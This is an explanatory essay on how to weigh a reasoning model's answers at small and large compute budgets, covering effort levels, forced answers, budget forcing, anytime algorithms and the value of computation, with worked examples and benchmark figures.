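# How to relate a reasoning model's answers at small and large compute budgets

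## What it means for a model to answer at different compute budgets

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The companies that sell these models let customers choose, at least roughly, how much reasoning goes into an answer, and the choice sometimes changes the answer. This affects engineers who weigh accuracy against cost, and anyone who tests a model at one setting and then relies on it at another. The question of what to make of a quick conclusion and a slow one that disagree is older than language models, and computer scientists and decision theorists have both worked on it.

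In one problem from *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of everyday reasoning built at Meta, a historian has a letter dated 4 October 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead, and asks which building hosted the meeting the letter describes. The right answer is that the meeting probably never happened, because ZIP codes did not exist until 1963. A model might name a building after brief thinking and point out the anachronism after long thinking. Anyone with the answer key can see that the second answer is better, but the historian has only the two answers and a rough idea of how much computation went into each. Longer thinking could also make the answer worse. The model might note the anachronism in its first few lines, then explain it away several pages later (by deciding the letter is a reprint, say) and name a building. The historian has to decide which answer to use without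 knowing whether the extra thinking helped.

### Tokens, chains and samples

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with roughly the same amount of computation for each token. The main way to make it do more computation on a question is therefore to have it write more. Training for reasoning does not seem to change this. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reasoning models use about the same effective depth per token as the ordinary models they are built on, and that their gains come from longer text.

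A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. In 2022 researchers elicited these chains by prompting. OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) and the openly released DeepSeek-R1 (2025) learned to produce them through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever tends to produce correct answers. Hu and colleagues say that long chains and self-checking emerge from this process. DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, and some of the methods below work by changing where the reasoning ends.

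A compute budget is the computation allowed for one answer, usually counted in reasoning tokens or set by an effort level. The same number of tokens can be arranged in different ways. For example, six thousand tokens can go into one long chain or three separate chains of two thousand. In the long chain, later steps can use, check or reverse earlier ones, but an early mistake can also spoil everything after it. Separate chains run independently, and their answers are then combined, most often by majority vote. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, tried both arrangements with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. The single chain scored 63.3% on the 2024 problems and the vote scored 53.3%. On the 2025 problems, the single chain scored 46.7% and the vote scored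 53.3%. Each year has thirty problems, so the methods differed by three problems in 2024 and two in 2025, which is too few to rank them.

### Ways of setting a budget

The usual way to control a model's compute budget in late 2026 is the effort level, a named setting sent with the question. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and defaults to high, according to Anthropic's *Effort*. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five names for that model. OpenAI's general guide adds two lower levels, none and minimal, for some other models, though the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept the none level. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three levels (low, medium and high) and defaults to medium, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

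An effort level is, in Anthropic's words, "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At every level, models adjust the length of their reasoning to the question, so a low-effort run on a hard problem can easily be longer than a high-effort run on an easy one. Levels with the same name also aren't equivalent across models. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5.

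In programming work, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort level affects more than the amount of thinking. It also influences the number of files the model opens, the amount of checking it does and the point at which it goes back to the user to ask for more context. This matters for the historian's question. If the high-effort run opened three more files, its answer rests on more evidence, and it is easy to see why someone would prefer it. The preference is harder to explain when both runs had the same information and differed only in how long the model reasoned about it.

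OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, which does more work per answer and which customers set separately from the effort level. Two answers from the same model at the same effort level can therefore have had quite different compute budgets.

A token cap limits the total output, including reasoning, and generation stops when the model reaches it. Google says that its cap is a hard cutoff that does not change how the model allocates its thinking. A small cap therefore often results in no answer rather than a brief, considered one. OpenAI warns that a run can hit the limit before any visible text appears, in which case the customer still pays for the reasoning, and advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

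Requesting a particular amount of thinking is more precise than setting a vague level but less strict than imposing a hard cap. Google's Gemini 2.5 models accept a number of tokens, from 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google notes that the model may overshoot or undershoot it. A user can also ask for short or thorough reasoning in the prompt, but the model may not comply.

Researchers with direct access to a model can be more precise by cutting off its chain of reasoning at some point and making it reply at once. This reply is called a forced answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this every 512 tokens. At each checkpoint they copied the chain so far, closed the thinking block in the copy, and asked for a final answer, allowing at most 48 tokens. The original chain continued undisturbed, so one chain yields a series of answers, one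 for each amount of reasoning.

When Zhou and colleagues truncated 160 chains without adding a demand for an answer, 69% produced no answer. Early in a chain, the wording of the demand also partly determines the answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested two wordings on identical partial chains. They produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Over all 46,360 pairs, the two wordings differed in accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so neither was simply a bad prompt. It seems better to think of an early forced answer as partly a product of the procedure than as a reading of an answer the model already holds.

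Budget forcing instead makes the model reason for longer. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the experimenter suppresses the ending and inserts "Wait", so the model continues. Iacobacci and colleagues, who took the technique from earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues, used it to guarantee a minimum length. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B scored 23.3% with no thinking, 46.7% with a minimum of 2,000 tokens, 63.3% with 6,000, 53.3% with 10,000, 73.3% with 20,000 and 66.7% with 24,000. The scores generally rise with the minimum length, with dips of two or three problems. Scores like these describe a model made to continue after it was ready to answer, and a model that continues because it has not finished may well behave differently.

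### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"The model does better when it thinks longer" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

Answering at different compute budgets can mean answering the same question in separate runs, some at low effort and some at high effort. Patel and colleagues compared scores from such runs for 11 models in 35 combinations of model and thinking level, normally asking each question five times. In several model families, the lowest and highest levels were 0.6 to 0.9 units apart on the benchmark's ability scale, where the whole leaderboard spans about three units. That difference is at least as large as the usual gap between one family and the next. Comparing separate runs is the right approach for someone choosing a setting.

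A single pair of answers, one from each budget, is weak evidence of the budget's effect, because models pick their tokens partly at random and two runs can diverge even at identical settings. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time at both low and high effort. If it runs once at each level, the chance that exactly one of the two answers is correct is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, even though the budget has no effect. Someone comparing the two budgets should therefore run each setting several times before reading anything into a disagreement.

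A different comparison takes an earlier and a later point of the same chain. Both answers share all the text up to the earlier point, so they can't differ because of how the chain began. The continuation still varies by chance, so Zhou and colleagues sample several fresh continuations from the same partial chain. This comparison is the right one for finding out how further reasoning affected an answer the model could already have given. It can't replace a comparison of effort levels, because a model set to low effort may finish its argument in 2,000 tokens, whereas a chain interrupted at 2,000 tokens may be halfway through a calculation.

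The weakest comparison sorts finished runs by length. Nobody set a budget for these runs, so their lengths vary for other reasons, such as the difficulty of the problem. Hu and colleagues mention that length may also reflect how close a problem is to the training data more than how much computation it needs. Zhou and colleagues ran a small DeepSeek model on competition mathematics with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every 512 tokens of length across all chains, but by only 2.4 points among chains that finished without being cut off. Most of the slope came from the longest groups, which included many chains that the cap had cut off. Reports of inverse scaling, in which performance falls as reasoning gets longer, therefore need to be rechecked if they rely on this kind of sorting.

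### The stop-now and finish probabilities

To compare two points of one chain, we use two probabilities. The stop-now probability is the probability that the model's answer is correct if it is forced to answer at a given point. The finish probability is the probability, judged at the same point, that the answer will be correct if the model reasons to the end. Zhou and colleagues call the first the commitment and the second the verdict.

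Their example has two chains, each with a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer. In the first, the answer available now has a 75% chance of being correct, so stopping gains 25 percentage points. In the second, it has a 25% chance, so stopping loses 25 points. A tool that predicts only whether a chain will end in a correct answer gives both the same score, although it is better to stop the first and continue the second. If only accuracy matters, stopping is better exactly when the current answer is more likely to be correct than the final one.

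The stop-now probability can change with the wording that forces the answer, and the finish probability can change with the sampling settings and the number of tokens remaining. Experimenters estimate both by sampling many answers to problems whose solutions they know. Anyone who asks a question because they do not know the answer, like the historian, cannot do this and needs a general policy for when a short and a long computation disagree. There are four main candidates.

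### Four views of the disagreement

The first view is to defer to the longer computation, because it could take into account everything the shorter one did and more. The second is to continue thinking only while the expected improvement in the answer is worth the extra compute, then use the current answer. The third is to treat the answers as evidence from several imperfect sources and pool them, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The fourth is to use the change in answers to test the reasoner. Someone who reasons well should not be able to predict which way their own opinion will move, so if more thinking shifts a model's answers in a predictable direction, something is wrong with how it reasons at one budget or the other.

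## The view that the longer computation should overrule the shorter

Most people trust a considered answer over a hasty one, and this preference is provably right for computer programs that can measure how good each candidate answer is and keep the best one. A reasoning model usually can't do this, so the case for deferring to the answers it reaches after more computation depends mainly on how often those answers have turned out to be right.

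### Anytime algorithms

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, considered a robot that identifies objects on a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot must identify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end, so it sometimes has plenty of time and sometimes hardly any. A program that always needs two seconds would be useless with one second left, and would leave eight seconds unused with ten. Dean and Boddy wanted programs that return some answer whenever they are stopped, with answers that improve in a well-behaved way over time, and named them anytime algorithms. Later writers also call them interruptible algorithms, to distinguish them from contract algorithms, which must know their budget in advance.

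A performance profile is a curve showing the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each amount of computation. Dean and Boddy described several shapes. An ordinary program's profile is flat at zero until the program finishes, then jumps to its full value. Others rise in a straight line, or rise quickly at first and then more slowly.

None of these curves ever goes down. For the robot, though, Dean and Boddy simply assume that the longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. They also say this assumption could fail, because deliberation can use up time the robot needs for acting, and the robot's observations can go out of date while it deliberates.

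Some algorithms don't need to assume that a later answer is at least as good as an earlier one. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) distinguishes algorithms with recognisable quality, which can quickly work out how good their current answer is while they run. Such an algorithm can return the best answer it has found instead of the latest, which guarantees that quality never falls.

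Suppose a delivery van has to visit five addresses and return to the depot. A program tries the addresses in random orders and adds up the distance for each. Its first six routes are 48, 52, 41, 45, 39 and 44 km long. If it returned its latest route, stopping after the sixth would give a worse answer than stopping after the fifth. If it keeps the shortest, its answers are 48, 48, 41, 41, 39 and 39 km. Write *L*(*t*) for the length of the route it tries at step *t*, and *B*(*t*) for the shortest so far. Then

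*B*(*t* + 1) = min(*B*(*t*), *L*(*t* + 1)) ≤ *B*(*t*).

A new route replaces the best one found so far only if it is better, so the result never gets worse during a run. The performance profile, which averages over many runs, therefore can't fall either.

Five addresses allow 120 orders, or 60 different routes if driving a route backwards covers the same distance. If exactly one route is the shortest, the chance that the program has found it after *t* random tries is 1 − (59/60)^*t*. That is 15% after 10 tries, 64% after 60 and 87% after 120. The extra tries help only because the program measures each route and keeps the shortest. If it returned its latest route instead, its chance of returning the shortest would be 1 in 60 however long it ran.

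If one run of this search stops early and another continues from the same point, the route from the longer run should overrule the route from the one that stopped. The longer run's route is at least as short, which anyone can check by adding up the distances.

### What carries over to a language model

A longer chain of thought still contains all its earlier steps. An ideal reasoner could therefore read the whole chain, notice if the later steps had gone wrong, and return to the earlier answer, so more thinking would never lower the expected accuracy of its answer.

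This argument requires the reasoner to tell good later pages from bad ones. The route program does this by addition, but a model deciding whether the historian's letter is a forgery or a reprint has no comparable calculation. It can write that one explanation seems more likely, though that judgement comes from the same model that may be making the mistake.

The model writes its final answer after it finishes reasoning. Its earlier candidate answers are still in the text, but nothing in the procedure makes it return to the best of them.

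The argument is weaker still for separate runs. A high-effort run starts again without the reasoning from the low-effort run, and it may miss the ZIP code that the low-effort run found. It is therefore wrong to say that the high-effort run took into account everything the low-effort run did. Someone who defers to it needs a different reason, such as evidence that high-effort runs are right more often.

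### Tasks with a checker

In programming and mathematics, tools outside the model can often supply the missing measurement. Unit tests run code on examples with known correct results, and a proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language.

Suppose a model writes a correct program on 20% of its attempts. If a user takes the last of ten independent attempts, it has a 20% chance of being correct, the same as a single attempt. With a perfect test, the user can keep the first program that passes, which raises the chance of getting a correct one to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

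Real tests pass some incorrect programs. Suppose they pass every correct program and one in ten incorrect ones. If 20 of every 100 attempts are correct on average, 8 of the 80 incorrect ones also pass, so a program that passes is correct only 20/28, or 71%, of the time. More attempts help by making it more likely that some program passes, but they cannot raise the chance of selecting a correct one above 71%.

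Formal proofs come close to the perfect case. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the question the person intended to ask.

A checker also has to measure what the person wants. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* gives an example from FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that marks down unnecessary changes as well as errors. Opus 5 solved one task at low effort by changing a single character, but at xhigh effort its solution also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code. The low-effort answer was better by FrontierCode's standard, but someone who only ran unit tests might see no difference, or might assume that the more thorough-looking answer was better.

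### How much longer thinking has helped

When no checker is available, the remaining argument for deferring to the longer computation is the model's record. In an early and influential paper, *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on 1,000 worked examples and then used budget forcing to make it reason for longer. Accuracy on the thirty 2024 AIME problems rose from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The benefit had levelled off by the time they suppressed the end of its reasoning six times, and doing so too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The result showed that forcing more thought could raise a score, but thirty problems were too few to establish by how much.

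Patel and colleagues' benchmark study of 820 problems is much better evidence. The largest gain from low to high effort was 0.92 units of ability, for Claude 4.6 Opus. Turning thinking on also made a large difference. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored −0.85 with thinking disabled and +0.17 at medium effort. At the other extreme, raising GPT 5.4 Pro from high to xhigh effort added 0.012 units, well within the margin of error.

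The gains also depended on the type of problem. These are the average gains across models, in units of ability:

| Type of problem | Low to medium effort | Medium to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | +0.42 | +0.12 to +0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | +0.37 | +0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| Following constraints | +0.17 | +0.21 |

Spatial problems got most of their benefit from the first step, while logical problems continued to gain from the second. Problems that depended mainly on knowledge or retrieval gained least, which makes sense because a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. The answer from the longer computation therefore deserves more deference on a logic puzzle than on a question about who attended a meeting.

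Patel and colleagues treat empty and cut-off responses as missing data rather than wrong answers. GPT 5.4 failed to return a complete answer 2.3% of the time at xhigh effort, enough to pull its raw average below its average at high effort. Their ability estimate, which leaves out the failures, is higher at xhigh than at high. They attribute the failures to infrastructure, so leaving them out is reasonable when measuring what the model can do. A customer who needs an answer might care more about the raw average.

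Those models are no longer the newest, and the companies' headline results for newer ones make the effect of effort hard to see. OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's scores as "the maximum at any effort". The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* uses each model's highest available effort unless marked otherwise. One exception is Fable 5.2's own FrontierCode score, which comes from xhigh rather than max. A table of maximum scores can't show whether a score fell at higher effort. It resembles the route program's record of its best result, except that OpenAI can choose the best effort level after marking the answers, which the historian can't do.

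Fuller curves exist for some models from the second half of 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels. From low to max, its score on the company's Intelligence Index rose from 58 to 66, while its output rose about elevenfold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million. At xhigh it scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 at max.

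A separate listing by Artificial Analysis, apparently using a newer version of the index, gives Fable 5.1 scores of 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. Anthropic's charts for Opus 5, which The Decoder reproduced, also show small drops from xhigh to max on the coding benchmark Frontier-Bench v0.1 and the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of FrontierCode, said such a drop is expected on his benchmark because of the unnecessary rewriting, but his explanation may not apply to the other two.

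These results are a good reason to prefer a high-effort answer to a low-effort one from the same model. They give much less reason to prefer max effort to xhigh. They also don't justify comparing thinking time across models. For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported that the model led other frontier models on FrontierCode even at medium effort.

### From an average to a single disagreement

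These averages over hundreds of questions are some evidence about which answer to choose when two disagree, even though the historian has only one question.

Take a set of questions that a model has answered at both a short and a long budget. Let *a* be the share on which only the long answer is right, and *b* the share on which only the short answer is right. The questions that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy, so

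long accuracy − short accuracy = *a* − *b*.

If the model is more accurate on average at the long budget, then *a* is larger than *b*, so when exactly one of the two answers is right, it is more often the long-budget answer. This is probably the best argument for deferring to that answer when nobody can check either one, and it holds even if the model doesn't recognise or keep its best answer.

Higher accuracy at the long budget doesn't show how strongly to prefer the long answer. Suppose answers are right 60% of the time at the short budget and 70% at the long one. If only the long answer is right on 12% of questions and only the short answer on 2%, the long answer is right in 12 of every 14 disagreements in which one answer is right, or 86%. If those shares are 30% and 20%, it is right in only 60%. Both cases produce the same benchmark scores, so telling them apart requires comparing the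 answers question by question. The two extra correct answers in the s1 experiment, for example, could mean that the model gained two and lost none, or that it gained six and lost four.

The inference also depends on the new question resembling the ones in the benchmark. If the historian's question belongs to a type on which longer thinking lowers accuracy, the overall average will favor the less reliable answer.

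The historian may also have better evidence than the length of the reasoning. If an answer mentions the ZIP code, anyone can look up when ZIP codes began. If they did begin in 1963, the letter is suspect whichever run produced the answer. The historian should therefore prefer an answer from a short run whose reason survives checking to one from a long run that lacks such a reason.

### Using the short answer as a draft

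A system can defer to the longer computation and still make use of the shorter one. Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, use an early answer to save time when writing the final one. Partway through a chain of thought, their system forces an answer to use as a draft while the chain continues. When the chain finishes, the system goes through the draft from left to right and decides how much to keep.

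The system compares two probabilities for each token in the draft: *d*, the probability that the model would write it after the partial chain, and *p*, the probability after the full chain. It keeps the token with probability min(1, *p*/*d*), so a token with *d* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.3 is kept half the time. At the first rejection, the system draws a replacement from a distribution that corrects for the tokens it has been accepting, and the model continues from there. This guarantees that the final answers have exactly the same distribution as they would without a draft, so the short computation affects only how quickly they arrive.

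Valluri and colleagues also search the rest of the draft for passages the model can reuse. This search is approximate and doesn't have the same guarantee. They tested the method on two small open models. With Gemma-4-E4B-it, it reduced waiting time by 24.1% on ClassEval, a benchmark for writing whole Python classes. The search alone produced the full 24.1% reduction, and the exact rule alone produced 7.9%. With Qwen3.5-4B on HumanEval, where the programs are shorter, the reduction was only 2.9%. The method doesn't reduce total computation, because the system writes the draft while the main chain is still running.

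Valluri and colleagues call the full chain the verifier, but it measures only whether the model would write the same text after more thinking. Unlike a unit test, it doesn't check whether the text is correct. If the later reasoning has gone wrong, the system will tend to throw away a correct draft.

### Training fast answers to match slow ones

Developers can also train a model's fast answers on its slow ones. If the slow process is better, the model learns to give answers of similar quality immediately, and it can then use its thinking time to improve on them.

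DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2017, is the best-known success. Given a board position, its neural network immediately suggests moves. A search then uses the network to explore 1,600 simulated continuations, and usually finds better ones. Training adjusts the network so that its first suggestions come closer to the search's results. The next search starts with a better network, so it produces better moves to learn from. In the same year, Anthony, Tian and Barber applied a similar method to the board game Hex. They named it expert iteration, with the slow search as the expert and the fast network as the apprentice.

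Even after all its training, AlphaGo Zero's network never played as well on its own as it did with search. Its rating on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, was 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. In Go, then, the longer computation should still overrule the shorter one.

Go also has a check that most questions lack. Each training game ends with a winner under the rules, and the network learns to predict who will win. If the search favours bad moves, those moves lead to losses, and the network learns to rate the resulting positions lower.

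Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar loop, called iterated distillation and amplification, for questions that have no such score. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by dividing it into parts and giving them to several copies of an AI assistant. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. The person then works with copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

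The proposal depends on the person and the assistants together doing better than one assistant alone in every round. Suppose the person divides the historian's question into who wrote the letter, which city they were in and which buildings there held meetings, but doesn't ask any assistant whether the letter is genuine. The combined answer names a building, and training teaches the next assistant to name a building without hesitation, even if the old assistant would have noticed the ZIP code on its own.

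If the slow process is right 70% of the time and the fast one 60%, training the fast process to copy the slow one perfectly raises its accuracy to 70%. But if only the fast process was right on 20% of questions, it also learns the wrong answers to all of those. Developers who have a checker can discard the slow answers that fail before training on the rest, but those without one also train on the slow process's errors.

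Training a fast model to imitate the slow process also makes agreement between their answers weaker evidence that they are right, because the two will often agree even when both are wrong. If a historian gets the same building from a quick run and a long one, both runs may have made the same mistake.

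## The view that thinking should stop when it no longer pays

On this view, thinking has a cost, as a medical test does, and a reasoner should stop once the expected benefit of more thinking no longer covers that cost. In the Artificial Analysis figures for Claude Fable 5.1, moving from xhigh to max effort added one point to the model's score and about a dollar to the cost of each task. A customer may choose xhigh to save that dollar and accept that some answers will differ from those max effort would have given.

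### What a computation is worth

Decision theorists already measured the value of an observation by how much it improved the following decision on average. In 1968, Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good separately proposed valuing internal computation in the same way, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the proposal into a general theory around 1990.

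Write *b* for the reasoner's present beliefs and *b*′ for its beliefs after some computation *c*. The value of computation, in the form that *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes from Russell and Wefald, is then

value of *c* = E[worth of the best action given *b*′] − worth of the best action given *b* − cost of *c*.

The reasoner performs whichever computation has the highest value. When none has a positive value, it stops and acts.

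A computation that changes the reasoner's confidence but can't change its choice has no benefit under this formula. Suppose the historian has two candidate buildings and is 90% sure of one. If more thinking would move that to 80% or 100%, with equal chances, the historian names the same building either way and is still right 90% of the time. Suppose instead that the historian is only 55% sure, and more thinking would move that to 35% or 75%, again with equal chances. At 35% the historian switches to the other building and is right 65% of the time. Average accuracy becomes (65 + 75)/2, or 70%, a gain of 15 percentage points. The thinking is worth doing if the historian values that gain more than the time and effort it takes.

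Thinking may be informative even when it doesn't change the choice. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that the value of a single computation is the same as its information gain under log loss, a rule that scores a stated probability by its logarithm, but not for decisions in general. Revising 90% to 80% or 100% would help a historian who had to report a probability, but not one who only had to name a building.

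The cost in the formula is often delay rather than money. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes an automated system in an intensive-care unit. A patient's breathing is changing quickly, and the system has to estimate the probability of a condition before deciding whether to start a costly treatment. It makes the estimate by simulation, and the estimate becomes more precise the longer the simulation runs. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from one towards zero as the patient waits. The product rises and then falls, and the system should act when it peaks, even though another minute would still improve the estimate.

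Horvitz also gives the system a cruder method, which produces a useful estimate sooner but improves more slowly afterwards. Suppose the crude estimate is worth 60 after one minute and the simulation is worth 90 after five. If each minute of delay removes 5% of an estimate's remaining value, the crude method delivers 57 and the simulation about 70. If the patient suddenly runs short of oxygen and each minute removes 20%, the crude method delivers 48 and the simulation 29. The medical question hasn't changed, but the system should now use the crude method. The two methods may well give different answers, and the system would be right to act on the simulation's answer in the first case and the crude method's in the second.

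### Valuing one step at a time

A step of reasoning can be worth taking because it makes later steps useful. The full definition of a step's value, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) states it, therefore weighs the benefits of the step and its best continuation against the compute they use. To calculate the exact value of the next paragraph of a chain, a reasoner would have to plan everything it might write afterwards.

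In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) made the simplifying assumption that each step of computation could be valued as if it were the last one before acting. Their program for the board game Othello used this assumption and soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to judge a position. Russell and Wefald also show that the assumption is untenable in general.

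The historian's letter shows how it can fail. Suppose the answer that names a building is 60% likely to be right, and otherwise the letter is a fake. Searching the letter for a detail that anyone could date, such as a ZIP code, takes compute worth 5 points of accuracy and finds one half the time. Recalling when the detail first came into use takes compute worth another 5 points, and exposes a fake in 40% of the cases where there is a detail to check.

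The search alone can't change the answer. Even after finding a ZIP code, the reasoner thinks the letter is 60% likely to be genuine, so it would name the building. Valued as a last step, the search is worth 0 − 5 = −5 points, so the one-step rule stops. The two steps together have a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of replacing a wrong answer with a right one. They subtract an average of 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points, because the second step is needed only half the time. The one-step rule therefore rejects a plan worth 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 points.

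Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it favours another computation, the optimal policy computes too. They also proved that stopping is optimal if the rule would stop both now and in every situation that further computation could lead to. The historian's case does not meet this condition, because the rule would favour the second step once the search had found a ZIP code.

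Another of their theorems limits the average number of computations the optimal policy performs to at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. A reasoner that is 60% sure can gain at most 40 points, so if each step loses 5 points, it should take no more than eight steps on average.

Individual runs can rightly go on for much longer. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. The reasoner can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, but each simulation slightly reduces its final reward. If successes and failures are equal after fifty simulations, the reasoner is exactly as unsure as it was at the start, and another simulation is worth as much as the first one was. An optimal reasoner can therefore lose more reward to simulation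 than the decision was worth. For the same reason, the length of a chain of thought is not by itself a reason to cut it off, because only the expected net benefit of further thinking matters.

### Judging the whole program

The rules so far ask whether each computation is worthwhile, and answering that question takes computation as well. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging the program as a whole. If *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the average result of running program *l* on machine *M* in environment *E*, a bounded-optimal program is

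*l*\* = the *l* that maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), among all programs that *M* can run.

For tournament chess on a particular computer, this means the program that scores the most points within the time limit. A program that always found the perfect move would be better in theory, but no program can do that in the time allowed. Bounded optimality is possible, because at least one program must be the best of those the computer can run.

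One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a machine with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and return answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When a deadline arrives, the machine uses the best answer it has finished. If the designer knows the deadline will come after six seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds. The 7-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so running it alone yields 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one yields 0.2 if the deadline comes between the second and seventh seconds, and 0.5 if it comes later, for an average of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No other program does better, so the best program never runs the 7-second procedure, even though it is the machine's best. Running that procedure afterwards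 might give a different and better answer, but that wouldn't show that the designer chose badly.

If there is no deadline but each unit of running time reduces an answer's value by a constant *c*, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality minus *c* times its running time. A company choosing one effort level for a million customer questions faces nearly the same problem. The level with the highest average accuracy after subtracting the cost of computation will get some questions wrong that a higher level would have got right. The company chose the wrong level only if those errors cost more than the extra computation would have.

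But the answers themselves are still wrong. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. Thorstad argues that it can be rational to let quick reasoning stand in general, since checking everything takes a lot of effort, but that the belief it produces here is still irrational. He rejects the common view, which goes back to Herbert Simon, that whatever results from appropriate deliberation is rational.

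His distinction matters when comparing an answer from a short run with one from a long run. A good policy for when to stop thinking can still produce a wrong answer, and the quality of the policy is no reason to keep believing that answer once a better one is available. If the historian has both answers, the compute for the long run has already been used, and only the evidence for each answer is relevant.

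### Reasoning about how much to reason

Deciding whether to think takes thought. In Thorstad's example, a person working out how much to save for retirement this year could pick an amount, first choose a method for picking an amount, or first consider how to choose a method, and so on without end. If every decision needed a justification from the level above, nobody could rationally decide anything.

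In a footnote, Horvitz says that designers will have to use experience or rules of thumb to limit the effort spent on such higher-level reasoning. A limited amount of it can still help. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that choosing computations optimally is intractable, but that choosing them by a rough rule, such as the one-step approximation, has beaten planners that don't choose their computations.

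Under bounded optimality, the designer does most of the work. The program only has to contain a stopping rule that performs well, without proving that the rule is right each time it runs. The designer pays to find the rule once and spreads the expense over every later use, so $10,000 of testing adds one cent to the cost of each of a million answers.

The designer must still decide how long to look for a better program, so the regress partly remains. Russell and Subramanian found provably optimal programs only for very simple machines, and expected the strict standard to be hard to meet for larger ones. They also offered a looser standard, under which a program is acceptable if it would match any rival when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor.

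Thorstad replies that each level is a separate, ordinary decision. At high levels the best decision is usually to do nothing, because twelfth-order deliberation would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting. People also don't need to calculate at every level they do face, because they can respond to a feeling that a problem is difficult or that an answer is wrong.

This seems to answer the objection for practical purposes. A stopping rule can be useful without a complete justification, but the tokens it uses have to be counted against the tokens it saves. For example, forcing answers as often as Zhou and colleagues did adds up to 48 tokens to every 512, or 9%, before any savings.

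### The stopping identity

Zhou and colleagues also worked out the value of continuing a chain of thought. Let *S*(*t*) be the stop-now probability at checkpoint *t*, and *F*(*t*) the finish probability. Let *T* be the checkpoint at which the chain ends, and *Y* be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

When the chain has ended, the answer available is the final answer, so *S*(*T*) = *Y*. Adding up every change in *S* from now until the end makes the values in between cancel:

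[*S*(*t* + 1) − *S*(*t*)] + … + [*S*(*T*) − *S*(*T* − 1)] = *Y* − *S*(*t*).

Nobody knows *Y* at checkpoint *t*, so take the expected value of both sides given the chain so far. The expected value of *Y* is the finish probability, by definition, and *S*(*t*) already has its value. Therefore

expected remaining change in *S* = *F*(*t*) − *S*(*t*).

The gap between the two probabilities equals the average improvement in the answer from the model's further reasoning, or the expected loss if the gap is negative. The proof assumes only that the model continues in a fixed way and that the chain ends, which a token cap guarantees.

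Suppose one step remains in each of the two chains that have a 50% chance of finishing with a correct answer. In the chain whose present answer is 75% likely to be right, *S* will rise by 25 points if the final answer is correct and fall by 75 if it is wrong, for an average change of 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 75 = −25 points. In the chain whose present answer is 25% likely to be right, *S* will rise by 75 points or fall by 25, for an average change of +25 points.

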